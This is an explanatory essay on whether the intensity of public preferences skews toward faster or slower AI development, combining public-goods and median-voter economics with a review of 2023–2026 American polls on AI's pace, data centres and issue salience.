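# Which Way Intensity Skews Public Preferences on the Pace of AI Development

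## What does it mean for preferences about AI speed to be skewed by intensity?

The pace of AI development is the rate at which companies and laboratories build more capable systems and put them to use. Governments can slow it by rationing chips, licensing large training runs or requiring safety tests before release, and they can speed it up with subsidies, cheap power and lighter rules. The result affects everyone, and people disagree about what the pace should be. Polls, most of them American, tend to find more people who want AI to develop slower than who want it faster. But a poll of this kind gives the same weight to someone who slightly prefers "slower" as to someone who is deeply worried about the pace. If the people who care most lean the other way from the majority, the policy that wins a vote may not be the one that does people the most good by their own judgment.

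Comparing how strongly people feel requires a common unit. Economists mostly use willingness to pay (WTP), the most money a person would give up to get a change they want. A person's value of speed is the most they would pay for advanced AI to arrive a year sooner. Someone who would instead pay up to $200 for it to arrive a year later has a value of speed of −$200. People have a value of zero if they do not care about the pace, or if they like the present pace and would pay nothing to change it in either direction.

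Now line up a whole population by value of speed, from the person who would pay most for delay to the person who would pay most for haste. The median is the figure for whoever stands in the middle. The mean is the total divided by the number of people. The gap between the two is the intensity skew, which is pro-speed if the mean lies above the median and pro-caution if it lies below. (The median voter is a slightly different character: the person in the middle when everyone lines up by the pace they prefer. Someone may mildly favour a ten-year pause while a neighbour would pay a fortune for a single year, so the two line-ups can differ. But if more than half the population wants AI slower, and would pay at least something for that, both middles fall on the side of delay.)

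### An example with 100 people

Take a population of 100. Ten people would each pay $1,000 for a year's delay, and 54 would each pay $100 for it. Another 28 are indifferent. The last eight want AI sooner, and each would pay some amount X for a year's speed-up. The 50th and 51st people in the line both belong to the group of 54, so the median is −$100 whatever X happens to be. The mean does depend on X:

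mean = (−10 × 1,000 − 54 × 100 + 8X) / 100 = −154 + 0.08X

It passes the median once X exceeds $675, but it turns positive only once X exceeds $1,925.

| X, for each of the eight | Median | Mean | Skew | The total favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | −$100 | −$114 | pro-caution | delay |
| $1,000 | −$100 | −$74 | pro-speed | delay |
| $2,500 | −$100 | +$46 | pro-speed | speed |

In the middle row, where X = $1,000, the skew is pro-speed because the mean of −$74 lies above the median, yet this population would still pay $7,400 more for delay than for speed. We therefore need to distinguish whether the median person wants AI sooner or later, whether the mean lies above or below the median, and whether the mean is positive or negative. A pro-speed skew does not imply that people would, on balance, gain from more speed. For any X between $675 and $1,925, the skew is pro-speed but they would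 not.

The $675 threshold also depends partly on the people with no view at all. The ten strong opponents of speed are each $900 below the median, or $9,000 in total. The 28 indifferent people are each $100 above it, which offsets $2,800. The eight enthusiasts must offset the remaining $6,200, or $775 each, which puts them at $675. If the ten strong opponents were as lukewarm as the 54, the mean would be −$64 even with X at zero. That is above the −$100 median, so the skew would count as pro-speed even though nobody wanted speed. A pro-speed skew therefore doesn't prove that a passionate pro-speed minority exists.

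The mean is also sensitive to extreme values. If X stays at $1,000 for seven of the eight people but rises to $10,000 for the eighth, the mean goes from −$74 to +$16 while the median stays the same. One person in a hundred is enough to change the sign of the mean, and a poll of a thousand people would include about ten like that.

### Why votes follow the median

In 1948, the Scottish economist Duncan Black worked out why majority decisions settle on the middle position. Aldrich sets out the theorem's assumptions in *Duncan Black* (2023). Voters have single-peaked preferences, meaning each has one favourite point on a line of options and likes the others less the further they lie from it. Anyone may propose any option at any time, and the group votes on two options at a time. Suppose an odd number of voters are choosing a pace for AI, and the median voter's favourite has been proposed. A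 faster proposal would lose, because the median voter and everyone who wants a slower pace than the median voter form a majority against it. A slower proposal would lose to the median voter and everyone who wants a faster pace.

Congleton (2002), in *The Median Voter Model*, illustrates this with three friends choosing where to have lunch. Al wants to spend $5, Bob $10 and Charlie $20, and Bob's $10 restaurant would beat any other in a head-to-head vote. Charlie would lose two to one even if he were willing to give up a week's pay to avoid the $10 place, because the vote doesn't measure how strongly he feels. In 1957, Anthony Downs extended the argument to elections. If people vote for whichever of two candidates is closer to their views, the one closer to the median voter wins, so both have reason to move towards that voter. Congleton points out that opinion can therefore spread towards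 the extremes with little or no effect on policy unless the median moves too.

Single-peakedness is a real restriction, and views about AI could break it. Imagine three voters and three policies: a halt, a moderate slowdown and full speed. Al likes a halt best, then the slowdown, then full speed. Cathy prefers the slowdown, then full speed, then a halt. Bob believes that a half-hearted slowdown would merely hand the lead to a rival country, so he wants full speed, failing that a halt, and the slowdown least of all. A halt beats the slowdown, the slowdown beats full speed, and full speed beats a halt, each time by two votes to one. There is no stable winner, and Bob's two peaks are the cause. (The pattern is Congleton's, who gives it with unnamed options.)

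If people vote on two issues at once, such as the pace of AI and who should control it, a median voter exists only if tastes are spread very symmetrically. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which the mean voter's favourite is unbeatable even without that symmetry, provided that overturning it takes 64% of the votes. However, their mean is an average of people's tastes, not of what they would pay.

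These failures may not matter very much for American politics in general. Congleton cites work by Poole and Daniels in which a single dimension explains 80–90% of recorded votes in the US Congress. But he ties the median voter model's success to areas where the median voter can credibly understand and care about the policy. We can't assume that the pace of AI is one of those areas.

### Why efficiency follows the sum

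The date when advanced AI arrives is what economists call a public good (or a public bad, for those who dread it), because it is the same for everyone. Total demand for an ordinary good like bread is the sum of the quantities each buyer chooses. Since everyone shares the same quantity of a public good, economists instead add up what each person would pay for a little more of it.

Paul Samuelson gave the standard account in 1954, on just two and a half pages, as Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"*, notes. The Samuelson condition, in the form that Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, is

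MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MC

where MC is the cost of one more unit of the public good and MRS, the marginal rate of substitution, is the private consumption that a person would give up for that unit. In plain terms it is their willingness to pay at the margin. If the sum exceeds the cost, people could between them finance a bit more and all come out ahead. If the sum falls short, they could all gain by having less. For AI the individual terms can be negative, and the rule works in the same way. (It needs taxes that do not themselves discourage work, and Bergstrom spends most of the paper on what happens when they do.)

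Efficiency in this narrow sense means only that the total is positive, so one side could compensate the other, not that anyone offers to. If X is $3,000 in the example, the eight enthusiasts would pay $24,000 in total. That would cover the $15,400 that delay is worth to the 64 opponents and leave $8,600. This assumes that people would accept as compensation what they would have paid, which may not be true. Majority voting does not produce such deals because votes do not record how much each side would pay.

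The efficient amount also depends on who has the money. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, describes a two-person household in which Claude values the public good more than Dorothy does. If they have equal incomes, it is efficient to spend three fifths of their joint resources on it. That share falls towards a half as Dorothy gets more of the private consumption and rises towards two thirds as Claude does, even though neither person's tastes change. Adding up people's preferences about AI in dollars has the same property, since it gives the rich more weight.

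### When a vote gives the efficient answer

Bowen (1943), in *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources*, compared the ideal output of a public good with the output that people would vote for. As Bergstrom restates the result in *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* (1979), the two are equal if voters have equal tax shares and symmetrically distributed marginal rates of substitution. When n voters split the cost equally, each wants more of the good until their own marginal valuation falls to MC/n, where MC is the marginal cost. The median voter decides, so the vote settles on the output at which the median valuation equals MC/n. Efficiency requires the sum of the valuations to equal MC, so their mean must equal MC/n. In a symmetrical distribution the mean equals the median, so the vote produces the efficient output.

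The example of 100 people shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that a year's delay costs money to enforce and that everyone pays an equal tax for it. Keep X at $1,000. If the tax is $80 a head, the delay passes by 64 votes to 36, because everyone who wants it values it at $100 or more. But it costs $8,000 in all and is worth only $7,400, net of the enthusiasts' losses. The majority would approve a delay that costs more than it is worth at any tax between the mean value of $74 and the median of $100. The gap between the mean and the median is the intensity skew. With X at zero, the majority can instead reject a delay that is worth more than it costs. A tax of $120 would get only ten votes, though the delay would then be worth $15,400 and cost $12,000.

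Symmetry is a strong assumption. Bergstrom (1981), in a reprint of the article, adds that even with identical preferences and equal tax shares, majority voting is not in general efficient if incomes are distributed asymmetrically, as they are nearly everywhere. He proposes letting tax rates vary with income and other observable traits, so that those who stand to gain more also pay more and the majority's choice becomes efficient. He shows that this works for one class of societies. For AI, tax authorities would have to observe something that tracks how much a person hopes or fears from the technology, and income is at best a rough guide to that.

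### The intense minority

Political theorists raised the same difficulty as a question of fairness. Robert Dahl, in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), considered a bare majority that slightly prefers one option and a minority almost as large that very strongly prefers another. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote him as saying of majority rule that "probably no one would advocate the Rule for every situation." They also quote Henry Mayo, who granted in 1960 that it would offend common sense and fair play for a lukewarm majority of half plus one to overrule passionate dissenters. But Mayo called the case artificial and thought it would not arise, except possibly with alienated or permanent minorities.

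According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of old graduate-student notes on the book, Dahl found that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the US Senate reliably protects an intense minority, and he concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem. Economists have since tried to design such a rule. Under quadratic voting, people buy votes and pay the square of the number they buy, so each further vote costs more than the last. If everyone has the same chance of tipping the result, a person with ten times as much at stake buys ten times as many votes. Among the 100 people with X at $1,000, delay would win by 154 votes to 80 (counting one vote for each $100 at stake), and speed would win only with X above $1,925, exactly where the mean turns positive. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) shows that the equal-chances assumption is false,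 but that the results still approach efficiency as the electorate grows. An older hope was that voters could swap votes, giving way on matters they care little about. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024) treats the claim that this solves the intensity problem as dubious at best.

Whether intensity deserves extra weight is disputed. Kendall and Carey begin with two couples deciding how to spend the evening. Three of the four don't much mind, but Mr. Smith is tired and cares enormously about staying in to chat. Some theorists would conclude that he should get his way. Kendall and Carey reject the idea that a preference should prevail just because it is strong, but they think a political system that ignores strong preferences is unstable and loses cooperation it could have had. They also doubt that polls offering "strongly agree" and "mildly agree" measure intensity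 in any politically useful sense. That doubt applies to much of the polling on AI, and it is one reason to prefer evidence of what people would give up. A sum of money at least has the same units for everyone, even though $1,000 matters much more to some people than to others.

Dahl's case has one intense minority facing a majority that hardly cares. AI may have two intense minorities, and they want opposite things. Investors have money in AI companies, and developers have built careers on the work and often believe in it. People with a terminal illness may need a cure within a few years or not at all, and advocates of life extension hope that AI will slow or stop ageing before they die of it. All of these people might pay heavily to speed AI up by a year. On the other side are people with a high p(doom), meaning that they think AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.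 Someone who thinks that AI may well kill their children might give up most of what they own for a year's delay. Some people belong to both camps, such as a developer who expects AI either to cure ageing or to kill everyone, and it is hard to guess even whether they would pay for a speed-up or a delay.

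## Does the typical voter want AI to go faster or slower?

The median American wants AI to go slower, or at least doesn't want it to go faster. Five national polls from 2026 offered a choice between "too fast", "too slow" and "about right". In each, at least 57% chose "too fast" and no more than 8% chose "too slow".

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults between February 17 and 23 whether artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace", with "not sure" as a fourth option. Sixty-three percent answered "too quickly" and 2% answered "too slowly". In March, Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, asked 6,594 web panel members how they felt about "the current pace" of AI's advance, and 57% called it too fast.

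The Economist and the polling company YouGov ran two polls in May. YouGov reported that 71% of respondents to the first answered too fast. In the second, 65% answered too quickly when asked "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). The latest of the five polls was conducted in late September by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% thought the pace was about right.

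| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, leaving out the unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feb 17–23 | 5,119 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Blue Rose Research | March 11 | 6,594 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
| YouGov | May 9–11 | – | 71% | 27% | 2% | – | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 1,604 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
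| AP-NORC, from Labow | Sept 24–28 | 2,140 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – | 65% |

### Why the percentages differ

The drop from 71% to 65% in less than three weeks probably doesn't reflect a change in opinion. The three answers in the first May poll add up to 100%, with no figure for people who did not know. In the second, 12% did not know. Among the rest, 74% said AI was developing too quickly, slightly more than in the first poll, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

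Sampling seems to matter less. Pew and AP-NORC recruit their panels at random, while YouGov and Blue Rose use online panels that people volunteer for. The random samples gave 63% and 64%, and the volunteer panels gave figures both above and below that. AP-NORC's 8% for "too slow" is harder to explain, since it is four times Pew's share and the gap is too big to be chance. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that AP-NORC asked about AI in the US, and people who worry about China overtaking the US may answer that differently from a question about AI in general.

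Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think AI is moving too fast. The gap was nine points in YouGov's first May poll (77% against 68%) and 22 points in the September AP-NORC poll that Labow describes (76% against 54%). Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears China would gain from it. Some Republicans may have followed him between May and September, but the two pollsters' methods differ too much for the comparison to prove it. Even in September, a small majority of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast.

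Two other polls found smaller shares saying that AI was moving too fast. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of 1,502 registered voters said so in September. An April survey covered by Political Bytes (2026) found 44%, a plurality. If only 44% want AI slower and hardly anyone wants it faster, the median person is content with the pace or has no view, and their value of speed is zero. The five polls in the table point to a negative median instead, because more than half of respondents think AI is too fast even if everyone who was unsure counts as content.

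A positive median is much further away, because more than half of the population would have to want AI sooner. Even if every unsure person in Pew Research Center's survey wanted AI sooner, that share would be only 18%.

### How much slower?

People who say AI is moving "too fast" may differ on what speed they would prefer, and they aren't necessarily pessimistic about AI. Blue Rose Research also asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future development, and 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Since 57% thought AI was moving too fast, at least 16% of respondents must have thought so without being pessimistic.

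A survey from autumn 2025 comes closer to asking what people want. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to steer technology away from extreme risks, published it as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, reported the full results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). It surveyed 2,000 adults online between September 29 and October 5, recruiting them by text message and from a panel. Respondents read a description of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and then rated reasons for and against developing it. They did the same for "superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

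The survey also asked how each kind of AI should be developed. For superhuman AI, 30% answered never and another 34% wanted it only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. For expert-level AI, the figures were 17% and 40%. If we order respondents from most to least cautious, the median respondent is in the "only once it is safe" group for both kinds of AI, and so wants a conditional halt rather than a permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reports that Americans in its September 2026 poll want to slow AI development but not stop it.

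The length of that delay depends on how long people think it would take to show that AI is safe. It could be short for someone who expects proof next year, or in effect a ban for someone who thinks proof is impossible. About half of the respondents expected expert-level AI within two years and superhuman AI within five, so most of them probably thought the condition would matter within their lifetimes. But their answers can't be converted into a number of years or a dollar amount.

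Later polls on superintelligence, a common name for AI far beyond human ability, also found majorities against building it. In September 2026, 68% of voters backed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). The bill combines two policies, so voters who wanted the pause but had doubts about the ban may still have backed it. Over half of voters were opposed when asked the simpler question of whether companies should build superintelligent AI at all, Mousicos reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026), a few days before the November midterm elections.

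### Questions that find less demand for a slowdown

The largest survey in this area, Anthropic (2026), gives a rather different impression. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had YouGov survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over between November 1 and December 11, 2025, and published the results as the first wave of a series called the Anthropic Public Record. YouGov drew separate samples for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, 52 in all. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most of them and about 500 in Puerto Rico and five states with small populations. Each sample had quotas for age, gender, education and race, and the combined sample was then weighted to match the population. The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. The respondents came from an online panel, and a bigger sample doesn't correct for differences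 between panel members and everyone else.

One question asked what should happen to ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest, and recorded each person's top three measures:

| Measure | Share with it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Hold AI companies legally liable for harm | 47% |
| Prioritise safety over growth | 44% |
| Independent watchdogs with real power | 29% |
| Slow AI development for safety | 27% |

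About two months after this survey ended, Pew Research Center found that 63% of respondents said AI was advancing "too quickly." If the two samples are comparable, at least 36% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly but would not name slowing it down as one of their three main remedies.

The 27% is better read as a minimum for the share of people who favour a slowdown, because someone who liked four measures had to leave one out. Some of the 44% may also want much the same thing, since a company that really prioritised safety over growth would probably move more slowly. Still, the typical respondent was explicitly offered a slowdown and chose other measures.

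A much smaller study, Short and Casper's *Public Perspectives on AI Governance* (2025), asked about slowing AI without making respondents choose it over other options. It surveyed 300 working adults in California, Illinois and New York in March 2025 on 18 policy proposals. A majority supported every proposal except slowing the overall pace of AI development, which 38% supported. Labelling AI-generated content had the most support, at 91%.

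A sample of three hundred people in three states is too limited to establish the American median. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the 38% would have a margin of error of more than five points. But the result is hard to dismiss, because these people broadly supported regulation, with 75% of all their answers expressing support. All three states also lean Democratic, which should have raised the figure if anything, since Democrats are more likely to think AI is moving too fast.

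Some people who think AI is moving too fast may not want to slow it because they don't trust whoever would do the slowing. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. Anthropic found that 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, but when it asked about eight specific areas, a majority wanted more than a minimal role only in privacy and child safety. A person might be glad if advanced AI arrived a year later and still not want Congress to delay it. The value of speed concerns the date of arrival, not the policy, so weak support for a slowdown understates how much such people would like one to happen.

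It is also possible that many people want AI to be safer and don't mind when it comes. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government, as Ortutay and Sanders report, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. For these people, "too fast" may mean too fast for the present safeguards. With better safeguards, they might place no value on delay, and the median would be much closer to zero than 63% or 71% suggests. The "only once it is safe" answers fit this reading better than a general wish for AI to come later. Both explanations are probably true of some people, but the polls don't show how many.

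### How much depends on the wording and the sponsor?

Removing the middle option changes poll results substantially. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Another Fox News poll, published less than two months later, let people say that the pace was about right, and a third of them did. Six in ten said that the use of AI was moving too quickly, and less than one in ten favoured speed, according to *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026). A forced choice therefore inflates both camps with people who are fairly content with the pace. The same applies to the Harris Poll result in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), where 77% said that companies should go slowly and get AI right the first time, and the only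 alternative was to go quickly and accept mistakes.

Some poll results can be mistaken for preferences about the pace of AI development. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% less fast. People who were surprised by the pace may still be pleased with it.

People also tend to agree with whatever proposal they are shown in a survey. Future of Life Institute reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. But Bryson Gillette lists regulation "like software" among the three most popular approaches, ahead of the pause. At least 64% must therefore have supported regulating AI like software, and at least 28% must have supported both that and the pause. The two are hard to reconcile, because few governments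 make software companies prove that a product is safe before they develop it. Among the 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, but 39% of them also supported unrestricted development. A majority for any one option is weak evidence when people can endorse all of them. The question on how AI should be developed is more trustworthy because people had to choose.

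In that survey, respondents who did better on its test of AI's current abilities were more cautious. Of those who scored highest, 71% wanted expert-level AI never or only once it was shown to be safe, compared with 45% of those who scored lowest. However, people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more favourable to AI than average.

Several of the sponsors have a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute, which wants stronger controls on AI, claims in its summary that only 5% support the status quo of fast, unregulated development, but that figure counts only people who chose "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette counts 17% as "bought in" to expert-level AI by including people who would leave development to normal business processes, and it classes another 22% as ambiguous. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), a poll of 3,969 likely voters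 in eight states, comes from the AI Policy Institute, whose stated purpose is to teach the public and policymakers about the urgent need for oversight. Anthropic has a stake because it sells AI, and a different list of measures could have produced a different ranking.

These interests don't explain the basic result, though. Pew has no product or bill to promote, and its figure is 63%. Gold reports a much lower figure, one half, from a poll for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had spent money to defeat. If sponsors were creating the majority, that poll should have had one of the highest numbers. Sponsors' influence is easier to see in which questions they ask and which answers they put in the headline.

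### Earlier polls and other countries

Americans already preferred caution in 2023, and the wording mattered just as much then. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) drew on about 28 surveys from that year. When the firm Public First offered the option of continuing at around the same pace, 39% took it, 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to accelerate. The AI Policy Institute and YouGov instead gave people brief arguments to read, and 82% then said to go slowly and deliberately, against 8% for speeding up. Most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. Bevan recalls that in 2024, 58% told Pew that the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it had gone too far. Opinion has not moved steadily in one direction since. Gallup (2026) found that the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025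 to 27% in 2026, after two years of gradual improvement, though it remained somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024.

All of these figures are American. The US has only about 4% of the world's people, so the American median is weak evidence of the global one. American opinion still matters more for policy than that share suggests, because American voters elect the government that regulates many of the leading AI companies. China's government also oversees leading AI developers, but American polls don't measure what people in China want. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* draws on recent surveys from around the world, and argues that the public's views have received less attention than those of elites and experts.

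## Which side holds its view more strongly?

People who are wary of AI describe their view as strong more often than people who welcome it do. A headline percentage doesn't measure this difference. Mousicos reported that 58% opposed building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it, but many people in either group could be only mildly uneasy. Graded answers, such as "somewhat oppose" and "strongly oppose", at least separate mild unease from conviction.

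The widest gap concerns data centres, which house the computers that run AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys that the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center ran with a randomly recruited panel. In February and March 2026, 49% of 1,330 adults opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them, a ratio of 2.3 to one. Among those who answered "strongly", the ratio was 4.4 to one (31% against 7%), so opponents held their view more firmly than supporters. By June and July, strong opposition had risen to 44% and strong support had fallen to 5%. Democrats were more opposed than Republicans, but 36% of Republicans were strongly opposed and 6% strongly in favour.

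Other pollsters have offered graded answers to questions about AI itself. Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports a January 2024 survey in which 1,000 adults read a short argument for each side and placed themselves on a scale from 1 (speed up AI development) to 7 (slow it down). Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, asked Americans whether they saw AI as "a big threat", "concerning", "intriguing" or "exciting". Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, opposes federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. For its *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), Echelon Insights asked 1,012 likely voters what they would support or oppose in their own community, including a data centre "to power artificial intelligence".

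| Question | Strongest answer, wary against favourable | Ratio | All answers, wary against favourable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI down or speed it up (Verasight, 2024) | 24.0% – 9.6% | 2.5 | 47.0% – 24.3% | 1.9 |
| AI a threat or exciting (Toscano and Stone) | 36% – 8% | 4.5 | 71% – 29% | 2.4 |
| AI's impact on the US (Annenberg, summer) | 21% – 8% | 2.6 | 39% – 18% | 2.2 |
| Local data centres (Annenberg, spring) | 31% – 7% | 4.4 | 49% – 21% | 2.3 |
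| Local data centres (Annenberg, summer) | 44% – 5% | 8.8 | 61% – 14% | 4.4 |
| Local AI data centre (Echelon Insights) | 44% – 9% | 4.9 | 62% – 27% | 2.3 |

In every row, the strongest answers lean further towards caution than the overall split does. Most of the ratios come from rounded percentages, so the 8.8 could be anything from about 8 to 10. The result from Toscano and Stone probably exaggerates the difference, because "exciting" is not the exact opposite of "a big threat". Someone who expects AI to do enormous good, without being excited about it, might choose the milder "intriguing".

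Only Verasight asked about the pace of development. Of the people on the slow side of its scale, 51% chose the endpoint, compared with 40% of those on the fast side. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance, but the survey is nearly three years old, and 29% of respondents chose the midpoint.

There is strong enthusiasm in some groups and on some subjects. In Annenberg's summer survey, 16% of people who used AI often expected its effect on the country to be very positive and 13% very negative. Among people who had not used it in the past month, the figures were 2% and 34%. Medical research reverses the general pattern. In the spring, 28% expected AI's effect on it to be very positive and 8% very negative. But people who are very optimistic about AI don't necessarily want it to move faster. Of the 84 people in the spring survey who expected a very positive effect on the country,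 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 4% thought it had done too much, according to an earlier release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

The lean is milder when people judge arguments. Toscano and Stone showed respondents quotations from public figures without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment", a view compatible with any pace of development, and 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. The investor Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation split people almost evenly, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. Two other favourable statements drew clearly more agreement than disagreement. Thirty-five percent agreed with David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, that the US should cut red tape to help its companies win, and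 21% disagreed. Thirty-eight percent agreed with a passage by OpenAI's Sam Altman on faster scientific progress, and 18% disagreed.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2025) asked 2,818 US adults to rate similar statements in early 2025. On average, they rated the case for accelerating AI slightly below neutral and statements about AI's dangers and ethical problems above neutral. Rethink Priorities estimates that over two thirds of adults would rate a statement about risk more highly than the one about acceleration. An average rating reflects how strongly people hold their views, so if opponents of acceleration had been much more vehement than supporters, the average for that statement should have been well below neutral.

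### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

A person can strongly oppose something but rarely think about it. AI has low salience, meaning it ranks low among the issues people think or vote about. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* ranked it 29th of 39 issues in January 2026, although no other issue had gained as much importance over the previous year. In June, Echelon Insights asked voters to pick the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. One percent picked AI first and 3% picked it second, while 46% picked the cost of living first or second.

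The result depends on whether the pollster brings up AI. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. Fewer than 4% named AI. Yet *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of adults in the same survey said they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, not far below the 54% who were very concerned about the price of electricity.

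The midterm elections in November produced a dispute over the same point. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue for them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial one. In *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), the pollster Alex Lundry instead argues that the election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of it voters could see. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, including 23% who called them crucial, compared with 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living.

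Questions that made voters choose among issues favour Lundry's reading. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves roughly three in ten for everything else (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). The economy, healthcare and the war in Iran top Gallup's list in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026).

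Pollsters can easily inflate an issue's importance, as an experiment that Lundry describes shows. The polling firm TrueDot divided 1,952 registered voters at random. It asked half of them how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. In the same survey, 3% named data centres as the most important issue in their vote, which ranked data centres 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for the survey and may have hoped for a low figure, but sponsorship can't explain a 24-point difference between two random halves.

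Forced rankings are probably closer to willingness to pay than questions about a single issue, because both make people weigh AI policy against other things they want. The rankings suggest that a typical opponent of fast AI would not pay much to slow it. But the comparison is loose, since a voter could rank AI tenth and still give up a few hundred dollars for a year's delay.

### Weak opinions and non-attitudes

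A large majority can hold its view weakly. If 63 of every 100 people would each pay $20 for AI to arrive a year later, just one other person in that hundred who would pay $1,260 for it to arrive a year sooner would offset their combined $1,260.

Even the fear of extinction can be weak in this sense. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and ranked AI that high. Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for the magazine, think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Some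 respondents may also have answered "likely" because a pollster asked, without quite believing it.

The political scientist Philip Converse studied answers of that kind in the 1960s. He compared what the same people had told interviewers in 1956, 1958 and 1960 and found that many had switched sides back and forth on major issues, in a pattern that looked close to random. He concluded that these people had no real opinion and made one up to oblige the interviewer, and he called their answers non-attitudes. Later critics, notably Christopher Achen, blamed much of the instability on vague questions.

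Annenberg's two surveys allow a similar check, because 1,241 people took part in both. The correlation between a person's two answers was 0.55 on local data centres and 0.64 on AI's effect on the country, where 1 means that everyone keeps their place relative to the others and 0 means that the earlier answer is no guide to the later one. For the more factual question of how often they had used AI in the past month, it was 0.66. Opinions about AI's effect were therefore almost as stable as people's reports of their own behaviour. (The comparison flatters the opinions a little, since the 0.64 rests on about 150 fewer people, presumably because it leaves out those who were unsure.)

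Random answers can't explain why strong opponents outnumber strong supporters, because they make the two sides look more evenly matched than they are. People who choose blindly among five options should pick each one equally often. Only 5% chose "strongly support" in the summer, so at most about 25% of respondents could have answered randomly. If that many did, removing them would take five points from each end of the scale, leaving 39% strongly opposed and nobody strongly in favour.

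Optimists also seem less settled in their view than pessimists. When Blue Rose Research asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about AI's "future development", 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. Optimism more than doubled between the two questions, while pessimism hardly differed. The questions cover slightly different things, but many of those optimists evidently don't hold their view firmly enough to express it in answer to both.

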